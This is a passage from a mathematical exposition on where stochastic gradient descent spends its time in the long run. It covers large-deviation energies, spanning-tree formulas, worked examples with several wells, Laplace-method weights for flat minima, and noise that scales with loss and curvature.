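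In the sub-Gaussian condition, Azizian and colleagues also let σ∞² grow with the loss, but no faster than ‖x‖². A separate condition limits the size of the noise at x to a fixed multiple of 1 + ‖x‖. This excludes Gaussian noise, so they use a Gaussian truncated at a large radius.

The bound on the ratio of gradient to noise equals about 28.7d. For one parameter and σ∞ = 1, the slope far from the minima must exceed 5.4. The exact number was chosen to simplify the proof. If the gradients of the single-example losses are bounded, adding a penalty λ‖x‖²/2 to the loss meets the bound, because the total gradient then grows without limit while the noise does not. If the noise grows as fast as the gradient, the ratio is proportional to the batch size, and a large enough batch meets the bound.

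The transition costs are finite if a smooth path connects any two critical components and, at every point on the path, some average of the possible noise values can more than cancel the gradient. The double well of Shirokoff and Zaleski violates this condition when the noise is too weak relative to the gradient. The same analysis then applies separately to each group of components that SGD can travel between.

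Azizian and colleagues' results hold for every invariant measure of SGD and do not assume that there is only one. If there are several, they all have the same exponents.

### Why trees appear

The transition graph has one node for each critical component, including saddles and maxima, and an arrow with weight B_ij from every node i to every other node j. A spanning tree directed to i consists of one outgoing arrow from each node except i, chosen so that following the arrows from any node leads to i. The energy E_i is the smallest total weight of any such tree.

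Trees appear because the stationary distribution of any finite Markov chain has an exact formula in terms of them, the Markov chain tree theorem. Let p_jk be the probability that the chain moves from state j to state k, and let the weight of a tree be the product of the probabilities on its arrows. The stationary probability of i is then proportional to w_i, the sum of the weights of all trees directed to i. For three states,

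w₁ = p₂₁p₃₁ + p₂₃p₃₁ + p₃₂p₂₁.

The proof is a counting argument. In a stationary distribution, the flow out of each state equals the flow into it, so the w_i must satisfy

w_i Σⱼ p_ij = Σⱼ w_j p_ji, where j runs over all states except i.

Each term on the left is the weight of a tree directed to i with an added arrow i → j. Each term on the right is the weight of a tree directed to some j with an added arrow j → i. Either way, every state has exactly one outgoing arrow, and the arrows form exactly one loop, which passes through i. Conversely, given any such diagram, removing the loop's arrow out of i leaves a tree directed to i, and removing its arrow into i from j leaves a tree directed to j. Both sides therefore add up the weights of the same diagrams.

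For SGD, p_jk is about exp(−B_jk/η), so a tree's weight is about exp(−(total cost)/η). With r components, each node has r^(r−2) trees directed to it, a number that does not depend on η. For small η, the tree with the lowest total cost therefore dominates the sum, and w_i is about exp(−E_i/η), where E_i is that lowest cost.

The tree directed to i contains no arrow out of i, so the energy of component i measures how hard it is to reach i from everywhere else. The cost of leaving i enters the energies of all the other components.

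### The four theorems

Let μ be an invariant measure of SGD, and let U_i be the set of points within a small distance δ of component i.

Theorem 1 states that the shares depend exponentially on the energies. For any tolerance ε > 0, if δ and η are small enough,

|η log(μ(U_i)/μ(U_j)) + E_i − E_j| ≤ ε.

By the theorem, μ(U_i)/μ(U_j) equals exp(−(E_i − E_j)/η) up to a factor between e^(−ε/η) and e^(ε/η). With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the ratio can be off by a factor of e², or about 7, in either direction. If two components have the same energy, the theorem does not determine which has the larger share. It also does not specify how small η must be for a given ε.

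Theorem 2 states that a minimum dominates every saddle and every maximum. For each component i that is not a minimum, there is a minimum j and a constant c > 0 such that, for small η,

μ(U_i)/μ(U_j) ≤ exp(−c/η).

To prove this, Azizian and colleagues change one tree into another. From a saddle or maximum i, SGD can follow the gradient flow down to some minimum j at no cost, so B_ij = 0. They start with the lowest-cost tree directed to i, remove the arrow that leaves j, and add the arrow i → j, which gives a tree directed to j. The removed arrow had a positive cost, because leaving a minimum always does, and the new arrow has zero cost, so E_j < E_i. Unlike many earlier results on saddle avoidance, this argument does not require the Hessian to have a negative eigenvalue at the saddle.

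Under Theorem 2, a low-energy saddle can have a larger share than a high-energy minimum, as in the three-well example below.

Theorem 3 states that SGD spends almost all its time near critical points. If U is the set of points within δ of any critical point, then

μ(U) ≥ 1 − exp(−c/η)

for small η, with a constant c that depends on δ. The proof shows that the same holds for the neighbourhoods of the minima alone. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a minimum of curvature k, climbing to distance δ costs about kδ²/σ². The exponent is therefore about δ²/(2v), where v = ησ²/(2k) is the variance of the cloud of iterates around the minimum. The bound is informative only if δ is several times the width of this cloud.

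Theorem 4 states that SGD spends almost all its time near the components with the least energy, which Azizian and colleagues call the ground state. The bound has the same form as in Theorem 3, with U replaced by the neighbourhood of the ground state. By Theorem 2 the ground state consists of minima, but it need not contain the global minimum of f.

The four theorems concern invariant measures, which describe an endless run. They carry over to the occupation measure after n steps, for large enough n, if the squared gradient divided by σ∞² goes to infinity with ‖x‖. Minibatch noise fails this stronger condition at every batch size if it grows as fast as the gradient. The theorems give no estimate of how large n must be.

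The theorems also require the noise values to be drawn independently. Athreya, Bhattacharya and Borkar (2026), in *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon*, apply the theorems to the training of image generators called diffusion models, where the noise is dependent. During training, these models sometimes produce nearly the same images for long stretches. They attribute this to repeated collapses onto a fixed output, interrupted by a slower drift of other parameters. The noise in their model is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on the parameters, and they average over it on the grounds that it changes much faster than the parameters. Because the average also depends on the parameters, the resulting update is in general not the gradient of any loss, so they replace it with one that is. Their explanation is therefore a plausible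 interpretation of the theorems but does not follow from them.

### Reducing SGD to a finite chain

The tree formula holds for chains with finitely many states, while SGD moves in continuous space. To connect the two, Azizian and colleagues record SGD's position once every 1/η steps. Any invariant measure of SGD is also invariant for this subsampled chain, so it is enough to study the subsampled chain.

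The first step is to show that the subsampled chain rarely stays away from the critical points for long. Where the gradient is not zero, the flow moves quickly towards a critical point, and SGD can stay away only by deviating from the flow, which has a positive cost per unit of time. The probability that the chain stays away for more than N observations is at most exp(−α(N − a)/η), up to a constant factor, for some positive constants α and a.

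They then ignore all observations outside the neighbourhoods U_i. This leaves a sequence of visits, in which each observation inside a neighbourhood counts as a new visit even if SGD has not left since the last one. The large deviation bounds show that, starting from any point of U_i, the chain is in U_j after a certain fixed number of visits with probability

exp(−(B_ij ± ε)/η).

The number of visits has to exceed one because the path from i to j with the lowest transition cost may pass through other components. The estimate, including its exponents, is the same for every starting point in U_i, so the sequence of visits behaves like a chain with one state per component.

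A lemma of Freidlin and Wentzell then gives the invariant measure. If every transition probability is known up to a factor e^(±ε/η), the tree formula holds up to a factor exp(±(2r + 2)ε/η), where r is the number of components. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, this error does not affect the exponents.

The last step adds back the observations outside the neighbourhoods. The mean number of observations between two visits stays below a constant as η shrinks, so adding them back changes the shares by at most a constant factor, which is negligible compared with exp(−E_i/η).

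### Gaussian noise and the loss at each minimum

For Gaussian noise of the same variance σ² everywhere, the energies have a simple form. If a path goes from component i to component j, the reversed path costs less by 2(f_j − f_i)/σ², where f_i is the loss on component i. Since this holds for every path,

B_ji = B_ij − 2(f_j − f_i)/σ².

The quantity C_ij = B_ij + 2f_i/σ² is therefore the same in both directions. For two minima with a single barrier between them, C_ij is 2/σ² times the loss at the top of the barrier.

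Now take any tree directed to i. Every component except i has exactly one outgoing arrow, so the total cost of the tree is

Σ C_jk − Σⱼ 2f_j/σ² + 2f_i/σ²,

where the first sum runs over the arrows of the tree and the second over all components. The second sum is the same for every tree. The first does not depend on the directions of the arrows, and any tree can be directed to any node by reversing some of its arrows, so its least value is also the same for every i. This leaves

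E_i = 2f_i/σ² + constant.

The barriers determine how long SGD takes to cross them, but they affect only the constant, so to leading order the shares depend only on the losses at the minima. The ratio of two shares, exp(−2(f_i − f_j)/(ησ²)), equals the ratio of the stationary densities of the diffusion approximation at the two minima. For this noise, the diffusion therefore predicts the correct exponents for both the shares and the exit times.

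Azizian and colleagues prove that the same formula holds, with an arbitrarily small error, for a Gaussian truncated to a ball of radius R. They require R to be at least eight times the length of the gradient at each point, and 2^(d+4)(d + 1) exp(−R²/(16σ²)) to be small. When the dimension d is large, the second condition means that R must exceed about 3.3σ√d. A Gaussian vector typically has length about σ√d, so the truncation removes only extremely rare values.

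### The two-well example again

In the two-well example with σ² = 1, the critical components are A, B and the top of the barrier. Descending from the top has zero transition cost, so the lowest-cost tree directed to A has a total cost equal to that of the climb out of B, which gives E_A = 1.4. Likewise, E_B = 2.0, the cost of the climb out of A. A tree directed to the top must include both climbs, so the top's energy is 3.4. The energy differences match the differences in 2f_i/σ². For example, the loss at B is 0.3 higher than at A, and the energy is 0.6 higher.

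At η = 0.05, the share of B relative to A is therefore about e^(−12), or one step in B for every 163,000 in A. Because B is flatter at the bottom, the prefactors of the exit times raise this to about one in 60,000, but the theorem is not precise enough to establish corrections of this size. Halving the step size would reduce the ratio to e^(−24).

At η = 0.05, however, SGD leaves A by a single jump more often than by a gradual climb. It takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ steps to leave A and 4 × 10¹³ to leave B, so it spends a few percent of its time in B, over a thousand times the e^(−12) that the formula predicts. That value is still useful for comparing the leading-order effects of different kinds of noise.

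### The longest stay and the largest share

With more than two wells, the well that SGD takes longest to leave may have the smallest long-run share of its time. Suppose three wells a, b and c lie in this order on a line. Wells a and b have loss 0, and the barrier between them has height 0.1. Well c has loss 0.5, and the barrier between b and c reaches a loss of 2. The noise is Gaussian with σ² = 1.

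The transition cost is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 from a to b and from b to a, 2 × 1.5 = 3 from c to b, and 2 × 2 = 4 from b to c. The table omits the barrier tops because they add only zero-cost arrows to the trees below.

| Well | Cost of leaving | Cheapest tree directed to it | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | c → b → a | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |
| b | 0.2 | a → b and c → b | 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 |
| c | 3 | a → b → c | 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 |

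Ignoring prefactors, at η = 0.05 a visit to a or b lasts about e⁴ ≈ 55 steps, and a visit to c about e⁶⁰ ≈ 10²⁶ steps. Yet c has the highest energy, and its long-run share of the time is e^(−20), or about two billionths, of a's share.

This is because SGD hardly ever reaches c. It crosses between a and b every few dozen steps, but it goes from this pair to c only about once in e⁸⁰ steps. Each visit to c lasts e⁶⁰ steps, so SGD spends a fraction e^(−20) of its time there. The pair behaves like a single well with an exit cost of 4, which should be compared with the exit cost of 3 from c. The exit times of the individual wells do not give the pair's exit cost.

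Raising the barrier between b and c from 2 to 3 would add 2 to all three energies and leave the shares unchanged. SGD would visit c much less often but stay much longer each time.

The example also contains a saddle-type point with a larger share than a minimum. The top of the barrier between a and b has a loss of 0.1, so its energy is 3.4, compared with 4.2 for c. In the long run, SGD spends about e¹⁶, or nine million, times as many steps near this barrier top as near the minimum of c.

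### When the ground state is not the global minimum

The rule that the minimum with the lowest loss gets the largest share of time depends on the noise being Gaussian. Non-Gaussian noise with the same variance at every point can reverse the ranking, because the probability of a climb then depends on its slope as well as its height.

Suppose a barrier whose top has a loss of 0.5 separates two wells, P and Q. P's minimum has a loss of 0 and its wall has a slope of 0.25, so the top is at a distance of 2 from the minimum. Q's minimum has a loss of 0.2 and its wall has a slope of 0.9, so the top is at a distance of 1/3. The slopes are constant except at the ends of the walls, which are rounded.

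With Gaussian noise of variance 1, leaving P costs 1.0 and leaving Q costs 0.6. With noise of +1 or −1 at equal odds, which has the same variance, the cost per unit of distance is 0.52 on the gentle wall and 6.93 on the steep one. Leaving P then costs 1.04 and leaving Q costs 2.31:

| | Energy of P (cost of leaving Q) | Energy of Q (cost of leaving P) | Larger share at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
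| Gaussian noise | 0.6 | 1.0 | P, by a factor of about e⁸ ≈ 3,000 |
| Noise of ±1 | 2.31 | 1.04 | Q, by a factor of about e²⁵ ≈ 10¹¹ |

Counting steps confirms how hard it is for SGD to leave Q. On Q's wall the gradient cancels nine tenths of every uphill push, so each push moves SGD by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. SGD needs about 67 uphill pushes in a row to leave, which has probability 2^(−67), or about e^(−46) = exp(−2.31/0.05). On P's gentle wall, SGD can leave if about three out of four pushes are uphill over some 175 steps.

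The ground state is therefore Q, which has the higher loss and the narrower basin. A diffusion with the same variance would have P as its ground state. The noise here is the same everywhere, so the reversal comes only from the shape of the noise distribution. Malick illustrates another way the ground state can differ from the global minimum, using two wells with different noise strengths.

### The simulation on the Himmelblau function

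Azizian and colleagues illustrate the theorems with the Himmelblau function,

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² + x₂ − 11)² + (x₁ + x₂² − 7)².

The loss function has nine critical points: four minima, four saddles and a local maximum. The figure shows the distribution of 1,000 samples of SGD with η = 0.01 over 20,000 iterations, overlaid with the theoretical prediction. The samples form four peaks at the minima, and the two surfaces look alike. The caption omits the noise level and the starting points. Malick shows a similar comparison for Gaussian noise and gives the number of iterations as 1,000.

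The picture supports the claims that SGD concentrates near critical points and avoids saddles and maxima. It cannot test how the shares depend on energy, because all four minima have a loss of exactly 0. Under Gaussian noise they have equal energies, so all four belong to the ground state. Theorem 1 then implies only that no share is exponentially smaller than another, and Theorem 4 implies only that SGD concentrates at minima.

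The four peaks also do not prove that SGD crossed between basins. If the runs started at points scattered over the plane, each could have settled in the nearest basin and stayed there. We can estimate the noise needed for crossings from the loss at the saddles, which is 13.3, 67.7, 104.0 and 178.3. For a climb of 13.3, the exponent is 2 × 13.3/(0.01σ²) = 2,660/σ². To make this climb within 20,000 ≈ e^9.9 steps, SGD needs σ of at least about 16, ignoring prefactors. To connect all four minima, it must also pass the saddle at 104.0, which requires σ of about 46. Such a value is possible, since Azizian and colleagues used σ = 50 on another test function in their later paper on convergence times.

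The function also lies outside the assumptions because it grows like the fourth power of the distance from the origin, so its gradient is not Lipschitz. Beyond a distance of roughly 8 along the x₁-axis, a step with η = 0.01 lands farther out on the other side, and the iterates diverge. Gaussian noise would eventually carry an endless run there, even if the wait is astronomically long. The simulation therefore shows a long-lived intermediate state, not a true invariant measure.

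Testing the exponential law itself requires minima whose energies differ, but not by much more than η. With 1,000 samples and η = 0.01, a minimum whose energy is 0.07 above the lowest would appear about once, since e^(−7) is about 1/1,100. A minimum with a much larger gap would probably not appear at all, so a share of e^(−20) would look the same as one of e^(−40). The three-well function in the later paper has minima of unequal loss, but that experiment measured how long SGD took to reach the lowest one, so it tests the transition costs rather than the shares.

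## When several minima have equal energy

The theorem on exponential shares does not determine at which of several minima with equal energy SGD spends the most time. The ratio of the shares of two such minima could be a constant such as 10, a power such as 1/√η, or exp(1/√η), because all of these grow more slowly than exp(c/η) for any c > 0.

Such ties are common in neural networks with more parameters than training examples, because these networks can often fit every example exactly at many different parameter values, all with the same lowest loss. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) asked which of these global minima SGD can reach. They used a stability criterion, under which SGD with a given step size and batch size cannot remain at a minimum that is too sharp, or where the curvature varies too much between examples. This criterion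 excludes some minima but is not enough to determine how SGD divides its time among the others, for which we need the factor in front of the exponential.

### Laplace's method and the determinant weights

For constant Gaussian noise, the stationary density exp(−f(x)/D) of the diffusion, with D = ησ²/2, is a Gibbs density. Laplace's method approximates its integral near a minimum x*. When D is small, only points close to x* contribute, and there f is nearly quadratic. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian H, with eigenvalue λ, the integral is

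∫ exp(−λy²/(2D)) dy = √(2πD/λ).

Multiplying over all d directions gives the mass of the well:

exp(−f(x*)/D) × (2πD)^(d/2) / √(det H).

Two minima with the same loss have the same first two factors, so their shares are proportional to 1/√(det H). *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) attributes this result to Hwang, who proved it in 1980 for finitely many minima with positive definite Hessians.

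If two minima in one dimension have equal loss and curvatures 1 and 100, their weights are 1 and 1/10, so the flat minimum gets 91% of the time and the sharp one 9%. The density is equally high at both minima because their losses are equal, but the iterates spread over a region ten times narrower around the sharp one. In ten dimensions, with curvature 1 in every direction at one minimum and 100 at the other, the Hessian determinants are 1 and 10²⁰, and the flat minimum gets 10¹⁰ times as much time as the sharp one. If the curvatures differ in only one of the ten directions, the ratio is 10, as in one dimension. These ratios apply to SGD only if η is well below 0.02, since gradient steps at curvature 100 diverge when η exceeds that value.

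*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) generalizes this result. If the curvature is spread evenly over d directions, the ratio of the time SGD spends in two minima is the inverse ratio of their sharpness raised to the power d/2, up to a bounded factor. The paper also finds that the preference for flat minima strengthens as the ratio of step size to batch size falls. With constant Gaussian noise, the preference does not depend on this ratio, because D cancels when the losses are equal. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) concluded that SGD favors flatter minima in the long run whatever the batch size, although this may take exponentially long.

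The two minima in the two-well example have equal loss if we lower the loss at B from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss at A. The barrier height from B is then 1.0 and B's approximate curvature is 2 × 1.0/0.9² ≈ 2.5, compared with 12.5 for A. SGD's share of time in B is therefore √(12.5/2.5), or about 2.25, times its share in A. This is also the ratio of the wells' distances to the barrier, 0.9/0.4. For small η, SGD spends about 69% of its time in B.

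### How much loss flatness can outweigh

When the losses differ, the well with the lower value of

f(x*) + (D/2) log det H

has the larger share. The second term shrinks in proportion to η, so for any fixed loss the lowest minimum wins in the end. At η = 0.005 and σ² = 1, D is 0.0025, and the ten-dimensional advantage of 10¹⁰ offsets a loss difference of 0.0025 × 23 ≈ 0.058. At η = 0.0005 it offsets only 0.0058.

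The determinant term also grows with the number of parameters. If one minimum has half the curvature of another in each of 1,000 directions, its advantage at η = 0.005 offsets a loss difference of 0.0025 × 500 × log 2 ≈ 0.87. With a million such directions, the offset is about 870. The exponential theory holds the dimension fixed while η shrinks, so in a large network a realistic step size may be far too big for the energies alone to determine the shares.

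### The weights for SGD

Athreya and colleagues apply the determinant weights to SGD by replacing f/D with V/η, where V is the potential from large deviation theory. V equals the energy up to a constant at each critical component, and V = 2f/σ² for constant Gaussian noise. They show that if V has finitely many lowest points, each with a nonsingular Hessian, SGD concentrates on those points as η shrinks, with weights proportional to 1/√(det ∇²V).

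The same paper corrects a claim in works from 2017 and 2026 that the stationary distribution of SGD concentrates on the global minima of f. The correction is right in general, as the example of wells P and Q with noise of ±1 showed. The paper attributes the error to the scaling of the noise, which SGD multiplies by η, while the Langevin diffusion in the earlier works corresponds to a factor of √η. That explanation is incomplete, because SGD with Gaussian noise of constant variance also multiplies the noise by η and still favors the global minimum.

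*Stochastic gradient descent with discontinuity across a manifold*, by Vivek Borkar, a co-author of that paper, gives different weights. It puts the mass on the global minima of f in proportion to det ∇²V, although a few lines earlier Borkar notes that V may differ from f. By Laplace's method, the correct power of the determinant is −1/2, because each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian contributes a factor of 1/√λ through a Gaussian integral. Sharper wells are narrower and so get less mass. Weights proportional to the determinant itself would give the minimum of curvature 100 about 99% of the time, instead of 9%. The paper's formula for manifolds of minima does have the inverse square root in the numerator, but not in the normalising integral, so the probabilities do not add up to one.

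Even the corrected weights are not a theorem about SGD. Athreya and colleagues treat the invariant measure as proportional to exp(−V/η), whereas the large deviation results determine it only up to subexponential factors. Such a factor can differ from one minimum to the next and change the weights. A one-dimensional diffusion whose noise has standard deviation σ(x) shows how. Its stationary density is

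(1/σ(x)²) exp(−V(x)/η), with V′ = 2f′/σ².

Suppose two minima have the same V and the same curvature of f, but σ is 1 at the first and 2 at the second. The curvature of V is then four times smaller at the second, so the determinant rule alone would give it twice the share of the first. But the factor 1/σ² reduces its weight fourfold, so it gets half the share of the first.

For Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere, a formal calculation supports the determinant rule for SGD itself. If the invariant density has the form exp(−V/η + c), where V and c are functions of x, then requiring that one SGD step leave it unchanged gives V = 2f/σ² at leading order and c = ‖∇f‖²/(2σ²), up to a constant, at the next order. For a quadratic loss, this reproduces the exact variance ησ²/(k(2 − ηk)) of the iterates. Since c has the same value at every critical point, it does not change the minima's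 relative weights. The calculation is not a proof, because it assumes the form of the density.

### Why a larger set of minima wins

The minima of a network often form curves or surfaces instead of isolated points. Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, covered this case too: if the minima of a Gibbs density form smooth compact manifolds, the limiting distribution lives on those of the highest dimension. Around a manifold of dimension k, the loss rises in only d − k directions, so Laplace's method gives the mass

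(2πD)^((d−k)/2) × ∫ 1/√(det H⊥),

where the integral runs over the manifold and H⊥ is the Hessian in the directions perpendicular to it. Each extra dimension of minima removes one factor of √(2πD), and this factor goes to zero with D. Within the manifold, SGD spends more time where the walls are less steep.

For example, suppose the minima in a plane are a circle of radius 1 and an isolated point, all with equal loss and with curvature 1 in every direction in which the loss rises. The circle has mass 2π√(2πD) and the point 2πD, a ratio of √(2π/D). With σ² = 1, SGD spends about 16 times as long near the circle as near the point at η = 0.05, and about 160 times as long at η = 0.0005. The point's share of the time shrinks roughly as √η, slowly enough that it could still be noticeable at practical step sizes.

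Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022), in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, showed that the distance between a Gibbs density and Hwang's limit shrinks at least as fast as √D. They measured this distance by how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) obtains the same rate for a single manifold of minima.

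If a network has d parameters and fits N numbers exactly, with N below d, the solutions typically form surfaces of dimension d − N. Because these surfaces all have the same dimension, Hwang's theorem ranks them by their extent and by how steeply the loss rises around them. However, Gibbs densities are a poor model of minibatch SGD near these surfaces, because the noise vanishes where the network fits every example.

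### Counting volume instead of curvature

The determinant is zero, and the weights are meaningless, if the loss around a minimum grows more slowly than a quadratic in some direction. Wells of every shape can still be compared by volume. Let Vol(s) be the volume of the points in a well whose loss is less than s above the minimum. Since exp(−f/D) is the integral of (1/D) exp(−s/D) over all s above f, a well whose minimum has loss 0 has mass

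(1/D) ∫₀^∞ exp(−s/D) Vol(s) ds.

The factor exp(−s/D) cuts the integral off at s of order D. The noise keeps the iterates at about this height above the minimum, and the share of time they spend in a well is proportional to the volume available there. This is why they spend more time near a larger set of minima, even though no point in it has a lower loss.

Wang and Zhu use this formula for wells in which

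Vol(s) ≈ a s^λ (log(1/s))^(ν−1)

for small s. The mass is then a Γ(λ+1) D^λ (log(1/D))^(ν−1), where Γ is the gamma function. The number λ is the learning coefficient of singular learning theory, which studies models whose best parameters form irregular sets. At equal loss, the well with the smallest λ gets the whole limit. In the plane:

| Set of minima | Mass for small D, up to a constant |
|---|---|
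| Point, quadratic in both directions | D |
| Point, quadratic in one direction and quartic in the other | D^(3/4) |
| Point, quartic in both directions | √D |
| Closed curve, quadratic across | √D |
| Closed curve, quadratic across except at one point, where it is quartic | √D log(1/D) |

For isolated minima, Bras conjectured that the limit concentrates where the degeneracy is of the highest order. In several dimensions, if the loss around a minimum grows like the power qᵢ of the distance in each direction i, the mass there is proportional to D to the power Σ 1/qᵢ. In two dimensions, a minimum that is quartic in both directions has exponent 1/2, so as D goes to zero its mass becomes much larger than that of a minimum that is quadratic in one direction and of order eight in the other, whose exponent is 5/8.

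### How long a diffusion stays in a singular well

The volume of a well also determines how long the diffusion stays there. Wang and Zhu prove an Eyring–Kramers formula for two separate sets of minima of equal loss, which may be curves or have corners and crossings. If h is the height of the barrier, the mean time to reach the other set is approximately

C D^(λ−d/2) (log(1/D))^(ν−1) e^(h/D)

in flow time. The constant C depends on the volume coefficient a and on the Hessian at the saddle. For an ordinary minimum λ is d/2 and ν is 1, so the extra factors disappear and the classical law remains.

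The mean time to cross from one well to the other is the mass of the starting well divided by the capacity of the saddle, which measures how easily the diffusion passes through. Both directions use the same saddle, so the ratio of the two mean times equals the ratio of the masses. This agrees with the rule that the share of time spent in well 1 is T₁/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the mean times to leave wells 1 and 2. A diffusion in a ring-shaped well must reach the part of the ring near the saddle before it can leave, and it spends most of its time elsewhere on the ring.

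Wang and Zhu analyze a two-dimensional loss whose minima are a circle and an isolated point. The curvature across the circle vanishes at one place, so the circle has mass √π √D log(1/D). The isolated point has curvatures 4 and 2, so its mass is 2πD/√8. At D = 0.01, a stay near the circle should therefore last roughly 37 times as long as one near the point. This estimate is rough because the omitted terms are smaller only by a factor of log(1/D).

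The proof covers Langevin diffusion with constant noise on an analytic loss with periodic parameters, where every minimum-action path passes through a single ordinary saddle.

### SGD at a flat minimum

*Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee, 2026) proves a theorem for SGD itself in a single flat well. It covers convex losses with one minimizer, near which the loss grows like the distance from the minimizer to the power q ≥ 2, with q = 2 for an ordinary quadratic minimum. For small enough η, SGD has a unique invariant measure, and each step multiplies the distance between SGD's distribution and that measure, in a specially weighted metric, by at most 1 − cη^(q−1) for some constant c > 0.

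For q = 4 and η = 0.01, this bound allows a settling time of order η⁻³, or a million steps, compared with 100 for a quadratic minimum. The real slowdown is probably smaller. One noisy step takes SGD from the minimizer to a distance of order η, where the curvature is of order η² and a gradient step reduces the distance by a fraction of only about η³. But SGD spends most of its time much farther out, at a distance of order η^(1/4), where the curvature is of order √η. This suggests a settling time of about η^(−3/2), or 1,000 steps.

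The second part of their result is that, as η shrinks, the iterates divided by η^(1/q) converge in distribution to the stationary law of a diffusion in which the loss is replaced by its leading power. For q = 2 this gives the familiar Gaussian of width √η. For larger q the distribution is wider and no longer Gaussian, with a flatter top and thinner tails. If q differs between directions, the iterates spread furthest along the flattest ones, and on that scale their spread in the other directions vanishes as η shrinks.

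Zhang and colleagues illustrate the limit with SGD that estimates a median. The median minimizes a convex loss, which is quartic near the median if the probability density of the data vanishes quadratically there. The theory predicts a density proportional to exp(−2z⁴) for z, the iterate's distance from the median divided by η^(1/4). In a version with finitely many states, the exact invariant measure approached this density as η fell. The theorem does not strictly cover the example because the gradients are discontinuous.

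The theorem also allows dependent noise, in which case the long-run covariance replaces the variance of a single draw. In another version of the median example, successive noise values have correlation ρ, and the effective variance is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times the variance of a single draw, or three times when ρ = 0.5.

In one dimension with independent noise, the limit is the Gibbs density of the local loss, so SGD's distribution within a single flat well is the one Laplace's method assumes. The theorem covers convex losses, which have only one well, so it does not give the share of time SGD spends in each of several wells. Calculating those shares for flat wells would also require the ratio of the exit times to within a factor close to 1, which neither the large deviation estimates nor the diffusion approximation provides. For q above 2, the theorem requires the noise at the minimizer to exceed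 some fixed size with positive probability, so it excludes flat minima at which a network fits every example.

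## Noise that varies with loss and curvature

The Gaussian calculations so far have mostly assumed noise of the same strength everywhere, but the strength of minibatch noise depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ, which changes from place to place. For squared loss near a minimum, the variance in each direction is roughly proportional to the loss times the curvature in that direction. With such noise, SGD can spend the most time in a flat minimum even when a sharper one has lower loss. At a minimum with zero loss, the noise vanishes and SGD may never leave.

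### Why the variance follows the loss and the Hessian

Suppose a model with parameters x predicts φᵢ(x) for example i, whose label is yᵢ. The residual is rᵢ = φᵢ − yᵢ and the squared loss is rᵢ²/2. Its gradient is rᵢ∇φᵢ, the size of the error times the sensitivity of the prediction to the parameters. For minibatches of s independent draws, the noise covariance is

Σ(x) = (1/s) [ (1/m) Σᵢ rᵢ² ∇φᵢ∇φᵢᵀ − ∇f∇fᵀ ].

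In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin, Liu and Ueda simplify this expression with four approximations:

- Near a minimum ∇f is small, so they drop the last term.
- They assume that rᵢ² is uncorrelated with the matrix ∇φᵢ∇φᵢᵀ across examples. The average of the product then equals the product of the averages, and the average of rᵢ² is 2f.
- The Hessian of f is the average of ∇φᵢ∇φᵢᵀ plus the average of rᵢ∇²φᵢ. They drop the second part, which contributes little to the large eigenvalues.
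- They treat the average of ∇φᵢ∇φᵢᵀ as constant throughout the basin.

The result is

Σ(x) ≈ (2f(x)/s) H,

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. The factor f appears because a low loss means small residuals, which shrink every example's gradient. The factor H appears because a direction that leaves all predictions unchanged has neither curvature nor noise. Most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network are close to zero, so the noise moves SGD in only a few directions.

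Mori and colleagues tested the second approximation, which they call decoupling, on a small network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. From the start of training to epoch 500, the exact and simplified matrices had similar eigenvalues, except for extremely small ones, though their eigenvectors could still differ. In two larger networks with squared loss, the total noise variance fell in proportion to the loss late in training, but not early, when the sensitivities were also changing. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the variance was less clearly proportional to the loss at intermediate stages, and at small losses it fell as the square of the loss.

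The proportionality to H is also approximate. In a solvable model, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves it up to constant factors, bounding the variance in each direction by multiples of the curvature. In trained networks, *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds that the covariance and the Hessian have nearly the same eigenvectors, but that the variance grows as a power γ of the curvature. In fully connected layers, γ lies between 1 and 2 and is typically about 1.4.

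### Exit times that depend exponentially on curvature

An earlier theory used the curvature but not the loss. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) take the covariance to be H/s. They argue that the average of ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ estimates the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data determine the parameters and is close to the Hessian near a minimum. For squared loss, the formula above reduces to H/s when the mean squared residual, 2f, equals 1. On a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between the entries of the covariance and those of the Hessian reached 0.999.

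In a direction with curvature k, the diffusion then has the temperature ηk/(2s), which is higher at sharper minima. Inserting this into Kramers' calculation gives the mean exit time

(2π/|k_b|) exp[ (2sΔf/η) (θ/k_a + (1 − θ)/|k_b|) ],

in flow time. Here Δf is the height of the climb, and k_a and k_b are the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle in the direction of escape. The number θ, between 0 and 1, divides the climb into a part with the noise found at the minimum and a part with the noise found at the saddle.

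With constant noise, the curvature at the minimum affects only the prefactor of the exit time. When the noise varies with loss and curvature, the curvature at the minimum enters the exponent. Xie and colleagues conclude that SGD favors flat minima over sharp ones exponentially, whereas gradient descent with added constant noise favors them only polynomially. The exponent is also proportional to s/η, so a larger batch lengthens the exit time exponentially unless the step size grows in proportion.

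The simulations covered 100 exits for each setting, on a ten-dimensional test function and on small networks trained on four datasets. As predicted, the logarithm of the exit rate was linear in the batch size, 1/η and the inverse of the sharpness. Sharpness was varied by replacing f(x) with f(√c x), which multiplies every curvature by c and leaves the barrier height unchanged. This also brings the barrier closer by a factor of √c, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of flatness from that of width.

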